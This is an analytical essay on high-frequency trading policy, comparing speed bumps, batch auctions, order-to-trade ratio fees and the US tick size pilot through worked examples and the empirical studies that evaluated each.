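Suppose the best bid is $50.00, the best ask is $50.02, and an investor's pegged sell order is at $50.01. The best bid and ask then jump to $50.05 and $50.07. A fast firm can get a buy order to IEX in 200 microseconds, while IEX needs 300 to learn the new prices and move the pegged order to $50.06 (both times are invented). Without the delay, the firm buys at $50.01. With the 350-microsecond delay, its order arrives after 550 microseconds, when the investor's price is already $50.06. The delay protects the investor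 because IEX does not apply it to its own price updates.

A delay on liquidity-taking orders also protects ordinary quotes, because the exchange still processes cancellations immediately. Eurex, a German exchange, began testing a delay of one or three milliseconds on some share options in June 2019. Three milliseconds is at least 300 times the usual winning margin in London's trading races, so a market maker would no longer need the fastest equipment to cancel a quote before someone trades against it. However, it can use the extra time to cancel for any reason, not only in response to public news.

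In a batch auction, arriving first within the interval gives no advantage. Budish and colleagues suggest an auction every 100 milliseconds. If a sniper is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the market maker, the difference matters only when news breaks in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, about one time in a thousand. Even then, the nine snipers all want the same share, and the exchange sells it to the highest bidder. They bid the price up from $50.01 to about $50.05, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

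### TSX Alpha's delay

In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that would trade immediately. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that the delay helped fast market makers on Alpha but hurt market makers elsewhere and the market as a whole. Alpha's market makers could watch trading on other exchanges during the delay and cancel their quotes before an order reached them.

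An investor who wants 3,000 shares might send an order for 1,000 to each of three exchanges. Two of the orders trade immediately. Alpha delays the third, which gives its market maker time to see the other two trades, guess that a large buyer is at work and withdraw its offer. The investor then pays more for the last 1,000 shares. No public news has changed the share's value, and the market maker has learned only of the investor's own order. The other two market makers had no warning, so they bear more of the cost of trading with large buyers.

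A Bank of Canada study, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that Alpha's redesign had changed trading costs across the whole market. The two results are hard to reconcile because Alpha introduced a new fee structure and minimum order sizes along with the delay. The consultancy Greenwich Associates points out that this made it impossible to isolate the delay's effect. Alpha also handled only about 5.4% of Canadian trades, according to Markets Media, so even a large effect on its own customers might barely show in a market-wide average. The evidence that Alpha's market makers avoided unwelcome orders is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much this cost everyone else.

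A fixed delay should cause less of this harm than a random one. If Alpha always waited exactly two milliseconds, the investor's broker could send Alpha's order two milliseconds early, and all three would trade together. The same fixed delay on every exchange would also remove the warning, because no exchange would trade ahead of the rest. Alpha's experience is a good reason to distrust a random delay on one exchange among many, but it is weaker evidence about a delay shared by all exchanges.

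### A laboratory race

Field studies rarely show how much firms spend on speed, because the firms keep it secret. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, therefore ran an experiment with 56 students at the University of Toronto. In each round, a computer acting as market maker offered something worth 100 coins for free, and the students, mostly in groups of three, raced to take it before the computer withdrew the offer. Beforehand, each student could spend part of a budget of 10 or 20 coins on a faster order and keep the rest.

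| Who faced the delay | Budget spent on speed, fixed delay | Budget spent on speed, random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | – |
| Students and computer | 75% | 71% |
| Students only | 60% | 59% |

As the theory predicts, a fixed delay for everybody changed nothing. A delay for the students alone cut spending by about a fifth, and longer delays cut it further. The students kept spending because they still had to beat each other as well as the computer. Theory also predicts that a random delay for everybody will increase spending, since a fast order is worth more when rivals may be delayed, but the experiment showed no such increase.

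Delays may work better in real markets than in this experiment. The computer took five seconds on average to cancel, so under the model, delaying the students by a fixed *d* seconds multiplied their chance of winning by e^(−*d*/5). This factor is 0.82 for one second and 0.37 for five, the longest fixed delay in the experiment. A real market maker can cancel within microseconds, so a delay of three milliseconds would leave snipers a far smaller chance. The students may also differ from a firm with shareholders in how much they will pay for speed.

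Khapko and Zoican also cite two field results that suggest liquidity improves when the fastest traders lose some of their advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov found that liquidity improved when rain disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York. Hu found tighter spreads after the SEC approved IEX as an exchange. The rain is the cleaner test because weather does not depend on market conditions, whereas IEX's approval changed both its legal status and the reach of its delay.

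### Taiwan gives up batch auctions

The best real test of batch auctions was the Taiwan Stock Exchange's switch from them to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The exchange had matched orders every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to hold such auctions all day, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found a substantial rise in adverse selection, the loss a market maker takes when trading with someone better informed or faster. The model of the race predicts this rise. Other components of trading costs fell, which offset some of the increase. Trading volume rose, and they consider latency arbitrage the likely reason.

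Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) concludes that the same switch was a success. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong to account for the pandemic, and reports narrower spreads, steadier prices and higher volume. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-speed trading firms and would lose business if exchanges adopted batch auctions, so its conclusion warrants some caution. Both studies find that volume rose, but they differ on whether the extra trades benefit anyone.

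Either reading is uncertain because Taiwan switched to continuous trading near the bottom of the pandemic crash. Markets around the world then calmed down, which would have narrowed spreads under any system. The comparison with Hong Kong corrects for this only if the pandemic affected both markets alike. Taiwan's batches had also lasted five seconds, fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and his co-authors propose. An investor or a hedging program loses much more by waiting five seconds, so the switch could have lowered some costs in Taiwan even if much shorter batches would be better than continuous trading.

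In theory, batch auctions can also have a drawback. Eibelshaeuser and Smetak show that market makers in a batch auction can charge more than their costs even when they compete perfectly. To fix this, they propose a small change that lets traders submit orders that depend on how far demand exceeds supply. In a laboratory market, by contrast, Aldrich and López Vargas found better liquidity with batch auctions than with continuous trading.

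### The legal fights in the United States

US law limits speed bumps in two ways. An exchange may not discriminate unfairly between its users, and Rule 611 protects only quotes that other traders can reach immediately. When IEX, then a private trading system, applied to become an exchange, its opponents argued that nobody could immediately reach a quote behind a delay. The SEC approved IEX in June 2016, interpreting "immediate" to allow a delay too short to defeat the rule's purpose. SEC staff said this meant a delay of less than a millisecond.

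Delays that apply only to liquidity-taking orders have fared worse. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed delaying these orders by 350 microseconds. Greenwich Associates believes the plan failed mainly because the exchange's quotes would have stayed protected under Rule 611 while it treated one group of traders worse. Cboe's EDGA exchange then proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds. The SEC rejected that proposal in February 2020, finding that the exchange had not shown that the delay was free of unfair discrimination.

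IEX also gives quotes extra protection through its D-Limit order. The order has a visible price, which IEX makes less generous when a formula predicts that the best price in the market is about to change. The formula predicts such a change for only a few seconds a day in a typical share. Anybody may use the order, and the 350-microsecond delay still applies to everyone. But because IEX's own system does the repricing, the order avoids snipers much as a pegged order does.

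The SEC approved D-Limit in August 2020. Citadel Securities sued, arguing that quotes would disappear while investors' orders were still on their way. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in July 2022, holding that the SEC had enough evidence that D-Limit would discourage latency arbitrage without unfairly harming other investors.

If the SEC rescinds Rule 611, one argument against one-sided delays will no longer apply, because no exchange will have to respect a quote that might disappear before an order reaches it. The ban on unfair discrimination, which is why EDGA's proposal failed, will remain.

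### Do prices need the fastest traders?

In the five-cent example, the price would reach $50.05 even without snipers, because the market maker has seen the same news and would cancel its old offer and post a new one. The sniper's purchase brings the correction forward by a few microseconds, too little to affect anyone's decision about what a company is worth. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of high-speed trading, that snipers keep prices accurate by removing outdated quotes.

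The argument is stronger for traders who discover something new. Research costs money, and a rule that made its results less profitable could leave prices less accurate in ways that do matter. Baldauf and Mollner modelled this problem and found that delays encourage research by restricting short-term speculation. They propose slowing liquidity-taking orders by as little as a few milliseconds. In *Research proposes a virtual speed bump for lightning-fast markets* (2019), Baldauf says both small and institutional investors would be better off. The result is theoretical, and TSX Alpha shows that the gain depends on what else market makers can see during the delay.

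### Why one exchange gains little by switching alone

Exchanges have a financial reason not to adopt batch auctions, even if the auctions would save investors money and so attract customers. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, exchanges earn more from data and fast connections than from trading fees. Trading firms pay extra to put a server next to the exchange's computers because the fastest firm gets the trade. If an exchange removed that advantage by switching to batch auctions, firms would no longer have this reason to pay.

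Budish, Lee and Shim examine whether the market will "fix the market", meaning whether exchanges will adopt batch auctions on their own. An example with invented figures shows why an exchange might not. Three exchanges each earn $50 million a year from selling speed. One switches to batch auctions, and its narrower spreads attract enough business to raise its income to $100 million for a year. The other two then copy it. None of them can sell speed any more, and competition keeps trading fees close to zero. The first exchange gained $50 million in the first year, but it earns about $50 million less than it originally did in each later year, which cancels the gain by the end of the second year.

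The exchanges therefore face much the same dilemma as the trading firms. Investors would benefit if every exchange switched to batch auctions, but none has good reason to go first. Even a new exchange, with no business from fast traders to lose, would have to expect others to copy it. A regulator could require every exchange to switch, but the mixed evidence from Taiwan makes that a hard decision. Speed bumps are cheaper to introduce, and an exchange can use one to attract a particular kind of customer, so, as Khapko and Zoican observe, exchanges design them for profit rather than to end the race.

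Speed bumps also don't remove another cause of the race. A wide tick size makes firms compete to be first in the queue at a given price, and an exchange with a speed bump still executes the orders in that queue by time of arrival.

### A standing cost, not a cure for crashes

Speed bumps and batch auctions address a small cost that investors pay every day. Nobody has shown that either prevents crashes. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested that batching would make very brief crashes less likely, because market makers who no longer fear snipers would offer larger quantities. This inference is plausible, but they presented no test of it in the letter.

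Budish and his co-authors argue in a follow-up letter that, under batch auctions, firms would no longer have to sacrifice reliable code for speed, and regulators would have a simpler record to study, with one state of the market for each interval. Every safety check takes time, so a firm competing on speed has a motive to leave some out. But regulators did not blame this motive for the failures at Knight or Citigroup, and slower trading would not have supplied the limits missing at either firm.

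*Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* comes closest to a test of batch auctions by taking the orders from a continuous market and matching them in batches. Auctions one second apart produce nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market, while auctions a minute apart make crashes noticeably less severe. The calculation keeps the orders fixed, so it cannot show how traders would behave if they knew about the batches. But it suggests that an interval long enough to end the speed race may be much too short to soften a crash.

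The Flash Crash supports the same conclusion. The E-mini fell for about 13 minutes, long enough for 7,800 auctions a tenth of a second apart. The selling program could have sold a little in each, and market makers who were already unwilling to buy would have had no more reason to bid. The auction that ended the fall collected orders for five seconds, fifty times the proposed interval, while nobody could trade.

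## Order-to-trade ratios and fees on cancelled orders

Speed bumps and batch auctions reduce the advantage of being first, but a firm can still send as many messages as its computers can handle. Some exchanges and regulators have therefore limited the order-to-trade ratio, which compares the orders a firm sends with the trades it makes. Others charge for every message or tax orders that traders cancel quickly.

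### Why programs cancel so many orders

Most cancellations probably have an innocent reason. A market maker has to keep its quotes up to date, so if the price moves 20 times before a single trade, it cancels and replaces its buy and sell quotes 20 times. It may also move its quotes after a trade to avoid buying more than it wants.

Records from the Toronto Stock Exchange support this explanation. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, identified 94 trader codes, out of 3,516, that sent unusually many messages, both in total and per trade. These codes produced about 82% of all messages. Limit orders that waited in the book, like a market maker's, accounted for 74% of their trading, though some of the codes may have belonged to programs working for large investors.

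Other firms send orders they don't want filled. They may be trying to slow down their rivals' systems (quote stuffing) or to mislead them about supply and demand, as Navinder Sarao did. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (2015), Friederich and Payne had no estimate of how common such abuse was and knew of only three successful prosecutions of HFT firms.

Honest and dishonest messages both use computers and data lines that everybody pays for. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compares this cost to road congestion. A toll makes drivers take account of the delay they cause, whatever the reason for their trip, and a charge on messages could work the same way. But a market maker's updates help keep spreads narrow, so a charge that discourages them could cost investors more than it saves.

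### The ratio in EU law

MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to transactions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) defines it by number and by volume:

ratio by number = (total number of orders / total number of transactions) − 1

ratio by volume = (total volume of orders / total volume of transactions) − 1

A firm with 50,000 orders and 500 trades has a ratio of 50,000/500 − 1 = 99 by number. If its orders averaged 200 shares and its trades 100, its ratio is 10,000,000/50,000 − 1 = 199 by volume. The exchange calculates both ratios for each firm in each security, at least at the end of every trading session. A firm breaks the limit if either ratio is above the exchange's maximum.

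An "order" here means a message. A new limit order and a cancellation each count as one. A change to a limit order counts as two, because it amounts to a cancellation and a new order, and a change to a two-sided quote counts as four. The firm with 50,000 orders may therefore have changed a single two-sided quote about 12,500 times, or once every two and a half seconds in an 8.5-hour day. Cancellations triggered by a kill switch don't count, so firms have no reason under the limit to hesitate before shutting down a faulty program.

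### Four ways to limit messages

| Rule | How it works | What a market maker with an outdated quote can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | A firm may not exceed a maximum ratio | Cancel freely until it nears the cap |
| Fee above a threshold | A firm pays for each message beyond a set ratio | Cancel at any time, for a known price |
| Tax on quick cancellations | The state taxes orders that a firm withdraws very soon after sending them | Cancel at once and pay, or wait and risk a bad trade |
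| Minimum resting time | The exchange refuses to cancel an order until it has waited for a set time | Nothing until the time is up |

A cap needs a penalty that firms cannot just pay and keep exceeding the cap. The penalties in the framework of India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) include suspending a member on all exchanges at once.

A minimum resting time is the strictest of the four for a market maker. In the five-cent example used earlier for speed bumps, ten equally fast firms race after each price jump, and the market maker loses nine times in ten. If the quote still had to rest, the market maker would lose every time, and each of the nine snipers would win one race in nine. With four investors per jump, half the spread, *h*, would then have to satisfy

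4*h* − (5 − *h*) = (5 − *h*)/9,

which gives about 1.09 cents instead of 1 cent. The increase is small only because the market maker in the example loses nearly every race anyway. One that usually cancels in time would have to widen its quotes much more.

### Three charges introduced in 2012

Milan, Canada and Oslo all began charging for messages within five months of each other. The last column of the table applies each scheme to a firm with 500 trades and 50,000 messages, assuming all the messages count.

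| Market | Start | Threshold | Charge | Firm's bill for messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 2 April | 100 orders per trade, each day | €0.01 per extra order, rising to €0.025 | Nothing, as it is exactly at the threshold |
| Canada | 1 April | None | About $0.00022 per message | About $11 |
| Oslo | 1 September | 70 orders per trade, each month | 0.05 kroner per extra message | 750 kroner |

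Oslo's exchange designed its fee to spare market makers. The exchange does not count orders that rest unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improve an order's price or size. If a market maker raises both its quotes by a cent, the higher bid does not count because it improves the price. The higher offer counts only if the old offer had rested for less than a second. The exchange also ignores trades worth less than 500 kroner, so a firm can't lower its ratio by making tiny trades.

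Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks whose order-to-trade ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day early in the year with stocks whose ratio never had. Between May and September, spreads and depth worsened slightly in the high-ratio stocks relative to the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

One possible reason is that the fee had very little effect. In May, a firm's ratio in a particular stock was above 50 in only 64 cases. By September the ratio in these cases had fallen by 36% on average, which the study attributes to the fee, but in the other 2,311 cases it had risen by 54% on average. Extreme ratios tend to move back toward the average, so part of this pattern would probably have appeared without a fee. The drop in the ratio was also not significant in the comparison between groups of stocks.

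The Milan exchange counted every order, however long it had rested. The charge rose to two cents per order above a ratio of 500 and to two and a half cents above 1,000, but no firm could owe more than €1,000 a day. Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and compared the two months before the fee with the two months after.

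Spreads in Milan did not change relative to the other countries. (Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 15% rise from this study, but no such rise appears in the 2015 article.) Depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Price impact, the distance the price moves over a run of trades, rose by around 45%. A small investor might not have noticed a difference, but a fund selling a large holding would have pushed the price down further.

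These are large effects for a fee of at most €1,000 a day. According to a study by CONSOB, the Italian regulator, only seven firms had average ratios above 100 before the fee. Afterwards the market's average ratio fell to 10 or less, and the fee raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms feared stricter rules if they did not cut back. The months they studied also fell within the European debt crisis, when investors were particularly worried about Italy. Matching companies by size and turnover would not remove the effect of those worries.

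A second study of Milan, Capelle-Blancard's *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (2015), examined liquidity and volatility from 2011 to 2013. By contrast, its published version reports that neither the fee nor a later tax on share trades had a meaningful impact. It is therefore uncertain how much depth fell, although the comparison with matched foreign stocks is good evidence that something changed in Italy.

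Canada's charge came from IIROC, which monitored trading on all the country's exchanges and billed firms for the cost. It had based the bills on firms' trades, and in April 2012 it began charging for messages too. Malinova and colleagues found that the number of messages fell by about 30% from March to April and that spreads widened by 9%. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports that messages from HFT firms fell by about 20%.

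The charge looks too small to explain the wider spreads. A market maker that sends 100 messages per trade would pay 2.2 cents for them, compared with the rebate of 62 cents or more that the exchange paid it on a typical 200-share trade. The researchers estimate that the fee on each trade also rose, from 2.2 to 5.5 cents. They think uncertainty was the main reason for the reaction. Each firm's bill depended on its share of all messages, so in April nobody knew what a message would cost, and the remaining firms would have to pay more if others left.

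If they are right, the response in the first month overstates what a fixed, published fee would do. The study also has no comparison group. It adjusts for expected volatility in the US, but anything else that changed in Canada that April could have affected spreads. However, the researchers cite a later study covering 19 months at a smaller Canadian exchange, which also found wider spreads.

Small investors did not pay significantly wider spreads on their market orders, but they did worse on their limit orders. Jørgensen and colleagues report that a later version of the study found that small investors' costs rose.

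### Taxes on cancelled orders

France introduced a tax aimed at high-frequency trading in August 2012, and Italy followed in October 2013. A tax on the value of a cancelled order can cost far more than a fee per message. At a rate of 0.01%, cancelling a €10,000 order would cost €1, a hundred times Milan's lowest fee.

There is little evidence about the effects of these taxes. France introduced its tax together with a general tax on share purchases, so comparing French trading before and after August 2012 cannot separate their effects. Capelle-Blancard's finding for Italy concerns the tax on share trades, which slow traders also pay.

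### Why the results differ

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions for orders that help other traders. Milan had no such exemptions, and Canada exempted only registered market makers, not the HFT firms that did the same work informally. This is plausible, but the Oslo data fit equally well with a simpler explanation, which is that most firms had no reason to change anything because the average ratio there was about 17 in the spring of 2012, far below the threshold of 70.

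India's experience also suggests that exemptions are not always better. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2022), in *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, studied a fee that India introduced twice in different forms. When the fee applied to all orders, ratios fell and market quality improved, because traders who posted quotes lost less to faster or better-informed traders. When it applied only to some orders, it had little effect. Perhaps more of India's excess messages came from traders trying to hit other people's quotes before they could be updated, and a broad fee mainly discouraged those traders.

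Firms could avoid Milan's fee by quoting on rival exchanges, but this option seems to have had limited effect, since depth fell across all exchanges combined. Milan had over 80% of the trading, and Friederich and Payne suggest that the other exchanges may have depended on its prices or on the same few market makers. Canadian firms could not avoid IIROC's fee by switching exchanges, because it charged for messages on all of them.

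India has since exempted more orders under SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), which took effect on 6 April 2026. According to *NSE Eases OTR Rules for Options Trading, New Norms Effective April 6*, orders for share options no longer count if they are within 40% or 20 rupees of the last traded price. The old band was 0.75%. The new rules also exempt program orders placed by designated market makers.

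A hypothetical example shows why the old band was too narrow for options. A share trades at 1,000 rupees, and an option on it trades at 10 rupees and moves by half a rupee for every rupee the share moves. If the share rises by 1 rupee, or 0.1%, the option rises by half a rupee, or 5%. The market maker's updated quote is then well outside the 0.75% band around the last trade, so it counts against the firm even though the firm is only following the share price. The 2022 study gives some reason for caution about wide exemptions, but its results are based on earlier fees.

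### Counting messages and proving intent

The main objection to all these rules is that a ratio measures how many messages a firm sends, regardless of why it sends them. In US options, quotes outnumber trades by thousands to one, so nearly every market maker would exceed a threshold of 100 just by keeping its quotes up to date.

A manipulator can also have a low ratio by number of messages. Suppose a spoofer enters and cancels ten fake orders for 10,000 shares each, and makes five real trades of 100 shares with five other orders. That is 25 messages for five trades, so the ratio by number is only 4. The ratio by volume is 200 if cancellations don't count toward volume, and higher if they do. This is a good reason to measure both, but a market maker who posts large quotes and rarely trades would also have a high ratio by volume.

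Defenders of the ratio reply that it only has to limit traffic, and that separate bans on spoofing and disruptive trading can deal with intent. But these bans are hard to write. In January 2026 the options exchange Cboe proposed one, Rule 8.23, through a fast procedure without public comment. The SEC paused the rule and opened it for comment, according to *SEC Hits Pause On Cboe's New Disruptive Trading Rule* (Kemnitz, 2026). Kemnitz, a lawyer at Katten, a firm that advises the financial industry, largely sides with the critics.

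Under the rule, traders could submit an order only to make a genuine trade or for another legitimate purpose, and the rule lists 11 purposes that Cboe considers illegitimate. It would ban orders that a trader, when entering them, intends to cancel before they can trade. A market maker expects to cancel most of its orders, but it is willing to trade on them until it does. The proposal therefore makes exceptions for cancellations in response to market changes, for two-sided quotes of unequal size, and for orders at several prices that hold a place in the queue.

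Much of the dispute concerns the words "or was reckless". Cboe's text says that the exchange may find intent if conduct was probably intended to disrupt the market or if it was reckless, meaning extremely careless. Similar rules at US futures exchanges require intent for some offences and only recklessness for others. Kemnitz warns that Cboe's wording could let it punish a firm for intending to mislead others when the firm had only been careless. If a faulty program repeatedly entered and cancelled orders, that might then count as spoofing.

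The proposal also says that Cboe will generally find intent if a trader's purpose was, for example, to induce others to act in the market. A spoofer has that purpose, but so does anyone who posts an honest offer and hopes a buyer will take it.

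## The tick size pilot: a randomised test of a market rule

The European debt crisis made the effect of Milan's fee on excess orders hard to isolate. When US regulators tested a wider tick size, they avoided this problem by choosing the affected companies at random. For two years from October 2016, exchanges quoted the shares of about 1,200 small companies in steps of five cents instead of one.

### Why the tick size matters to fast programs

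Most US exchanges fill the order with the best price first, and orders at the same price by time of arrival. A buyer who wants to trade sooner can therefore bid more or arrive earlier, and the tick size sets the minimum they must add to outbid others. If others are already bidding $10.00, the next possible bid is $10.01 with a one-cent tick and $10.05 with a five-cent tick. Outbidding them for 100 shares therefore costs at least $1 extra with the smaller tick and $5 extra with the larger.

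If hardly anyone will pay the $5, the buyers bid the same price and the fastest get the front of the queue. Those at the back wait longer and get worse trades. Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) explains that a bid at the back of a long queue tends to trade only after sellers have used up all the bids ahead of it, which is often just before the price falls.

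A very small tick causes a different problem, because a program can step in front of a waiting order by improving the price by a trivial amount. Patient traders then have less reason to display their orders. Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues (2022) describe the choice of tick as a trade-off between this undercutting and prices that are too coarse, in *When Does the Tick Size Help or Harm Market Quality?*

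### A rule meant for small companies

The pilot grew out of concerns about small companies' shares, not an effort to restrain high-frequency trading. US shares once traded in price steps, or ticks, of 12.5 cents, and switched to one-cent ticks in 2000–2001. The number of companies going public fell from a record 849 in 1996 to 87 in 2003. Some people in the industry blamed the smaller tick, arguing that narrow spreads left market makers and brokers too little profit to keep quoting small companies' shares and publishing research on them.

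In 2012 the SEC's staff reported to Congress that the one-cent tick was only one of many possible causes of the decline in IPOs, along with the end of the technology boom and easier access to private money. The House of Representatives still voted 412 to 4 in February 2014 for a bill to test a wider tick for smaller companies. The bill never became law, but that June the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design a pilot.

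A wide tick is an alternative to a quoting duty for securing liquidity. It lets market makers earn more on each trade without obliging them to quote.

### Three groups of 400 stocks

The exchanges and FINRA began with 2,399 stocks of companies worth no more than $3 billion. Each stock cost at least $2 and traded no more than a million shares a day on average. They sorted the stocks into thirds by company size, by share price and by trading volume, which gave 27 possible categories, and merged the nearly empty ones to leave 21. They drew stocks at random from each category, in proportion to its size, to fill three test groups of 400. The other 1,199 stocks kept the one-cent tick as a control group.

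In Group 1, traders had to quote in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In Group 2, they also had to trade in five-cent steps, except at the midpoint between the best bid and ask. Group 3 added a trade-at rule, which barred a dealer or private trading system from matching the best quoted price unless it was already displaying a quote at that price. Bartlett and McCrary (2020), in *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks*, explain that the SEC feared wider ticks would drive trading away from the exchanges without this rule.

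The table uses two invented stocks. With a one-cent tick, stock A has a spread of two cents and stock B a spread of seven. The table shows their quotes in each group, and the prices at which a dealer with no displayed quote could sell to an investor. It leaves out special terms, such as those for small investors and very large orders.

| Group | Stock A, quotes | Stock A, dealer's price | Stock B, quotes | Stock B, dealer's price |
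|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $10.00–$10.02 | Up to $10.02 | $20.01–$20.08 | Up to $20.08 |
| 1 | $10.00–$10.05 | Up to $10.05 | $20.00–$20.10 | Up to $20.10 |
| 2 | $10.00–$10.05 | $10.025 or $10.05 | $20.00–$20.10 | $20.05 or $20.10 |
| 3 | $10.00–$10.05 | $10.025 | $20.00–$20.10 | $20.05 |

An investor who buys 1,000 shares of A at the quoted price and sells them straight away loses $20 with the one-cent tick and $50 with the five-cent tick. For B, the loss rises from $70 to $100. But with the wider tick, rivals can no longer beat a market maker's quote in B by just one cent, so the market maker may be willing to quote $20.05 to $20.10, which would cut the loss to $50. One cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

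### Higher costs where the tick was too wide

Rosenblatt compared the period before the pilot with the period up to December 2017. The effective spread in the table is twice the difference between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best quotes, so it reflects what investors actually paid.

| Change | Control | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on offer at the best prices | +25% | +335% | +369% | +471% |
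| Quoted spread, relative to share price | +1% | +14% | +14% | +24% |
| Effective spread, in cents | −5% | +59% | +54% | +54% |
| Market makers' profit per share | +9% | +45% | +17% | +38% |
| Share of trading away from exchanges, in percentage points | +1.8 | +7.5 | +6.6 | −4.9 |

The effective spread rose from 2.82 to 4.50 cents in Group 1 and fell from 2.96 to 2.80 cents in the control group. The difference between these changes, 1.84 cents, is an estimate of the effect of quoting in five-cent steps. The change in this measure was not statistically significant in Rosenblatt's formal test. However, Rindi and Werner (2019) used records of individual trades and quotes in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* and found nearly the same increase, 1.75 cents or 46%. They attribute almost all of it to the quoting rule, because the trading and trade-at rules had only modest further effects on spreads.

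The increase was largest in stocks like A. Among Group 1 stocks with spreads below 2.5 cents before the pilot, Rosenblatt Securities found that the quoted spread nearly tripled relative to the share price. Rindi and Werner report that effective spreads more than doubled in stocks whose spreads had averaged five cents or less. The pilot's firmest result is that it harmed liquidity in stocks where the five-cent tick became binding. According to Barardehi and colleagues, the studies of the pilot consistently find this, including one by Chung, Lee and Rösch.

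The larger quantities at the best prices were largely a mechanical result of having fewer prices to choose from, according to *Tick Size Pilot Plan Threshold Analysis*, an SEC staff paper by Hu, Hughes and colleagues (2019). Suppose buyers want 200 shares at each price from $9.96 to $10.00. If they can bid only $9.95 or $10.00, and all choose $10.00, the quantity at the best price rises from 200 to 1,000 shares without any new buyer. Rosenblatt found that Groups 1 and 2 had about as much on offer within five or ten cents of the best price as the control group. Only Group 3 had clearly more at every distance.

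This weakens the case for wider ticks as a defence against cascades, because a market under heavy selling needs more bids as well as a rearrangement of existing ones. Barardehi and colleagues do find more total depth across the whole order book, but in stocks like A the extra orders were at least 25 cents from the best price, where only a very large sale would reach them. They also find that the wider tick harmed large orders less than small ones, and in some cases helped the large orders.

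### Longer queues and faster firms

The five-cent tick made it expensive to compete on price, and more orders were waiting at each price, so traders looked for other ways to get ahead in the queue. One way was to use "inverted" exchanges, which reverse the usual fees by charging the waiting order and paying a rebate to the incoming one. Brokers often send orders there first to collect the rebate, so a waiting order trades sooner. In Group 3, where the trade-at rule made it harder to trade off-exchange, the inverted exchanges' share of volume rose from 3.6% to 15.1%.

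The pilot also cut message traffic without a fee on messages. The midpoint between the best quotes changed four to five times as often in the control group as in the test groups, although each change was smaller. Group 1 had fewer cancellations within a millisecond. A wide tick therefore makes being first at a new price more valuable, but new prices appear less often. The pilot did not measure what firms spent on speed, so it can't show whether competing on speed became more or less expensive overall.

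Bartlett and McCrary studied who gained from the wider spreads. They considered the rise of about 40% in market makers' reported profits modest, given that the tick had become five times as large. They also found that the realised spread, which is what a market maker keeps after allowing for the price change that follows a trade, shrank within microseconds of the trade. This reduced the benefit, particularly for market makers that were not HFT firms.

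In the paper's example, a stock is quoted at $10.00 to $10.10. A slower market maker that owns no shares sells one at $10.10 and hopes to buy it back at $10.00. Faster firms notice the purchase and raise their bids to $10.05. The slower firm then has to join the back of the queue at $10.05, where it can earn at most 5 cents. It could instead buy at the midpoint, $10.075, on a private trading system and earn 2.5 cents.

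Rosenblatt's figures also suggest that much of the investors' extra cost did not become profit for market makers. The rise in Group 1's effective spread cost investors about 0.84 cents for each share they bought or sold at the going price, while market makers' profit rose by only 0.17 cents a share. The comparison is rough because market makers also make some of their trades against other people's quotes.

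In the pilot's stocks, one unnamed firm did 42% of market makers' trading and earned 62% of their profits. This fits the view that the benefits went mainly to a few very fast firms, but the data don't show how fast this firm was.

Some participants in the debate had money at stake. The exchanges and FINRA paid Rosenblatt, a broker, for its assessment, and a trade-at rule would bring the exchanges business. Citadel Securities fills many small investors' orders away from the exchanges, so it had the opposite interest. Academic researchers and SEC staff also reached the main finding on trading costs, so it does not depend on either side.

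### The dispute over other stocks

Hu and colleagues looked for a type of stock that benefited from the five-cent tick. They matched each test stock with the ten most similar control stocks and compared the results by spread, price, trading volume and other characteristics. A few stocks improved, but apparently at random, so they advised against searching further for a threshold.

Barardehi and colleagues, who also worked at the SEC, sorted the stocks by their spread before the pilot. Quoted spreads widened by about three cents in stocks whose spreads had been below ten cents, as in the examples of A and B. Spreads hardly changed in stocks where they had been 10 to 15 cents, and narrowed by about four cents where they had been wider. On most measures, stocks with spreads below nine cents before the pilot traded better with the one-cent tick, and those with spreads above 15 cents traded better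 with the five-cent tick.

The later paper, by Barardehi and colleagues, deserves more weight. Hu and colleagues used only the first four months of data and judged the pattern largely by eye, from a curve drawn through stocks with very different spreads. Barardehi and colleagues used medians, which a few extreme stocks cannot distort, and also studied the end of the pilot. When the one-cent tick returned, trading costs fell in the stocks with narrow spreads and rose in those with the widest spreads. The exact thresholds are less certain, because the researchers found them by testing many ranges of spread and applying a rule of thumb.

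Researchers also disagree about the pilot's effect on the accuracy of prices. Hu and colleagues found that prices became noisier, while Rindi and Werner think prices may have reflected new information faster. Barardehi and colleagues found that prices became less efficient within the day, but found no change in efficiency from one day to the next. Some extra noise is unavoidable when the price can move only in five-cent steps.

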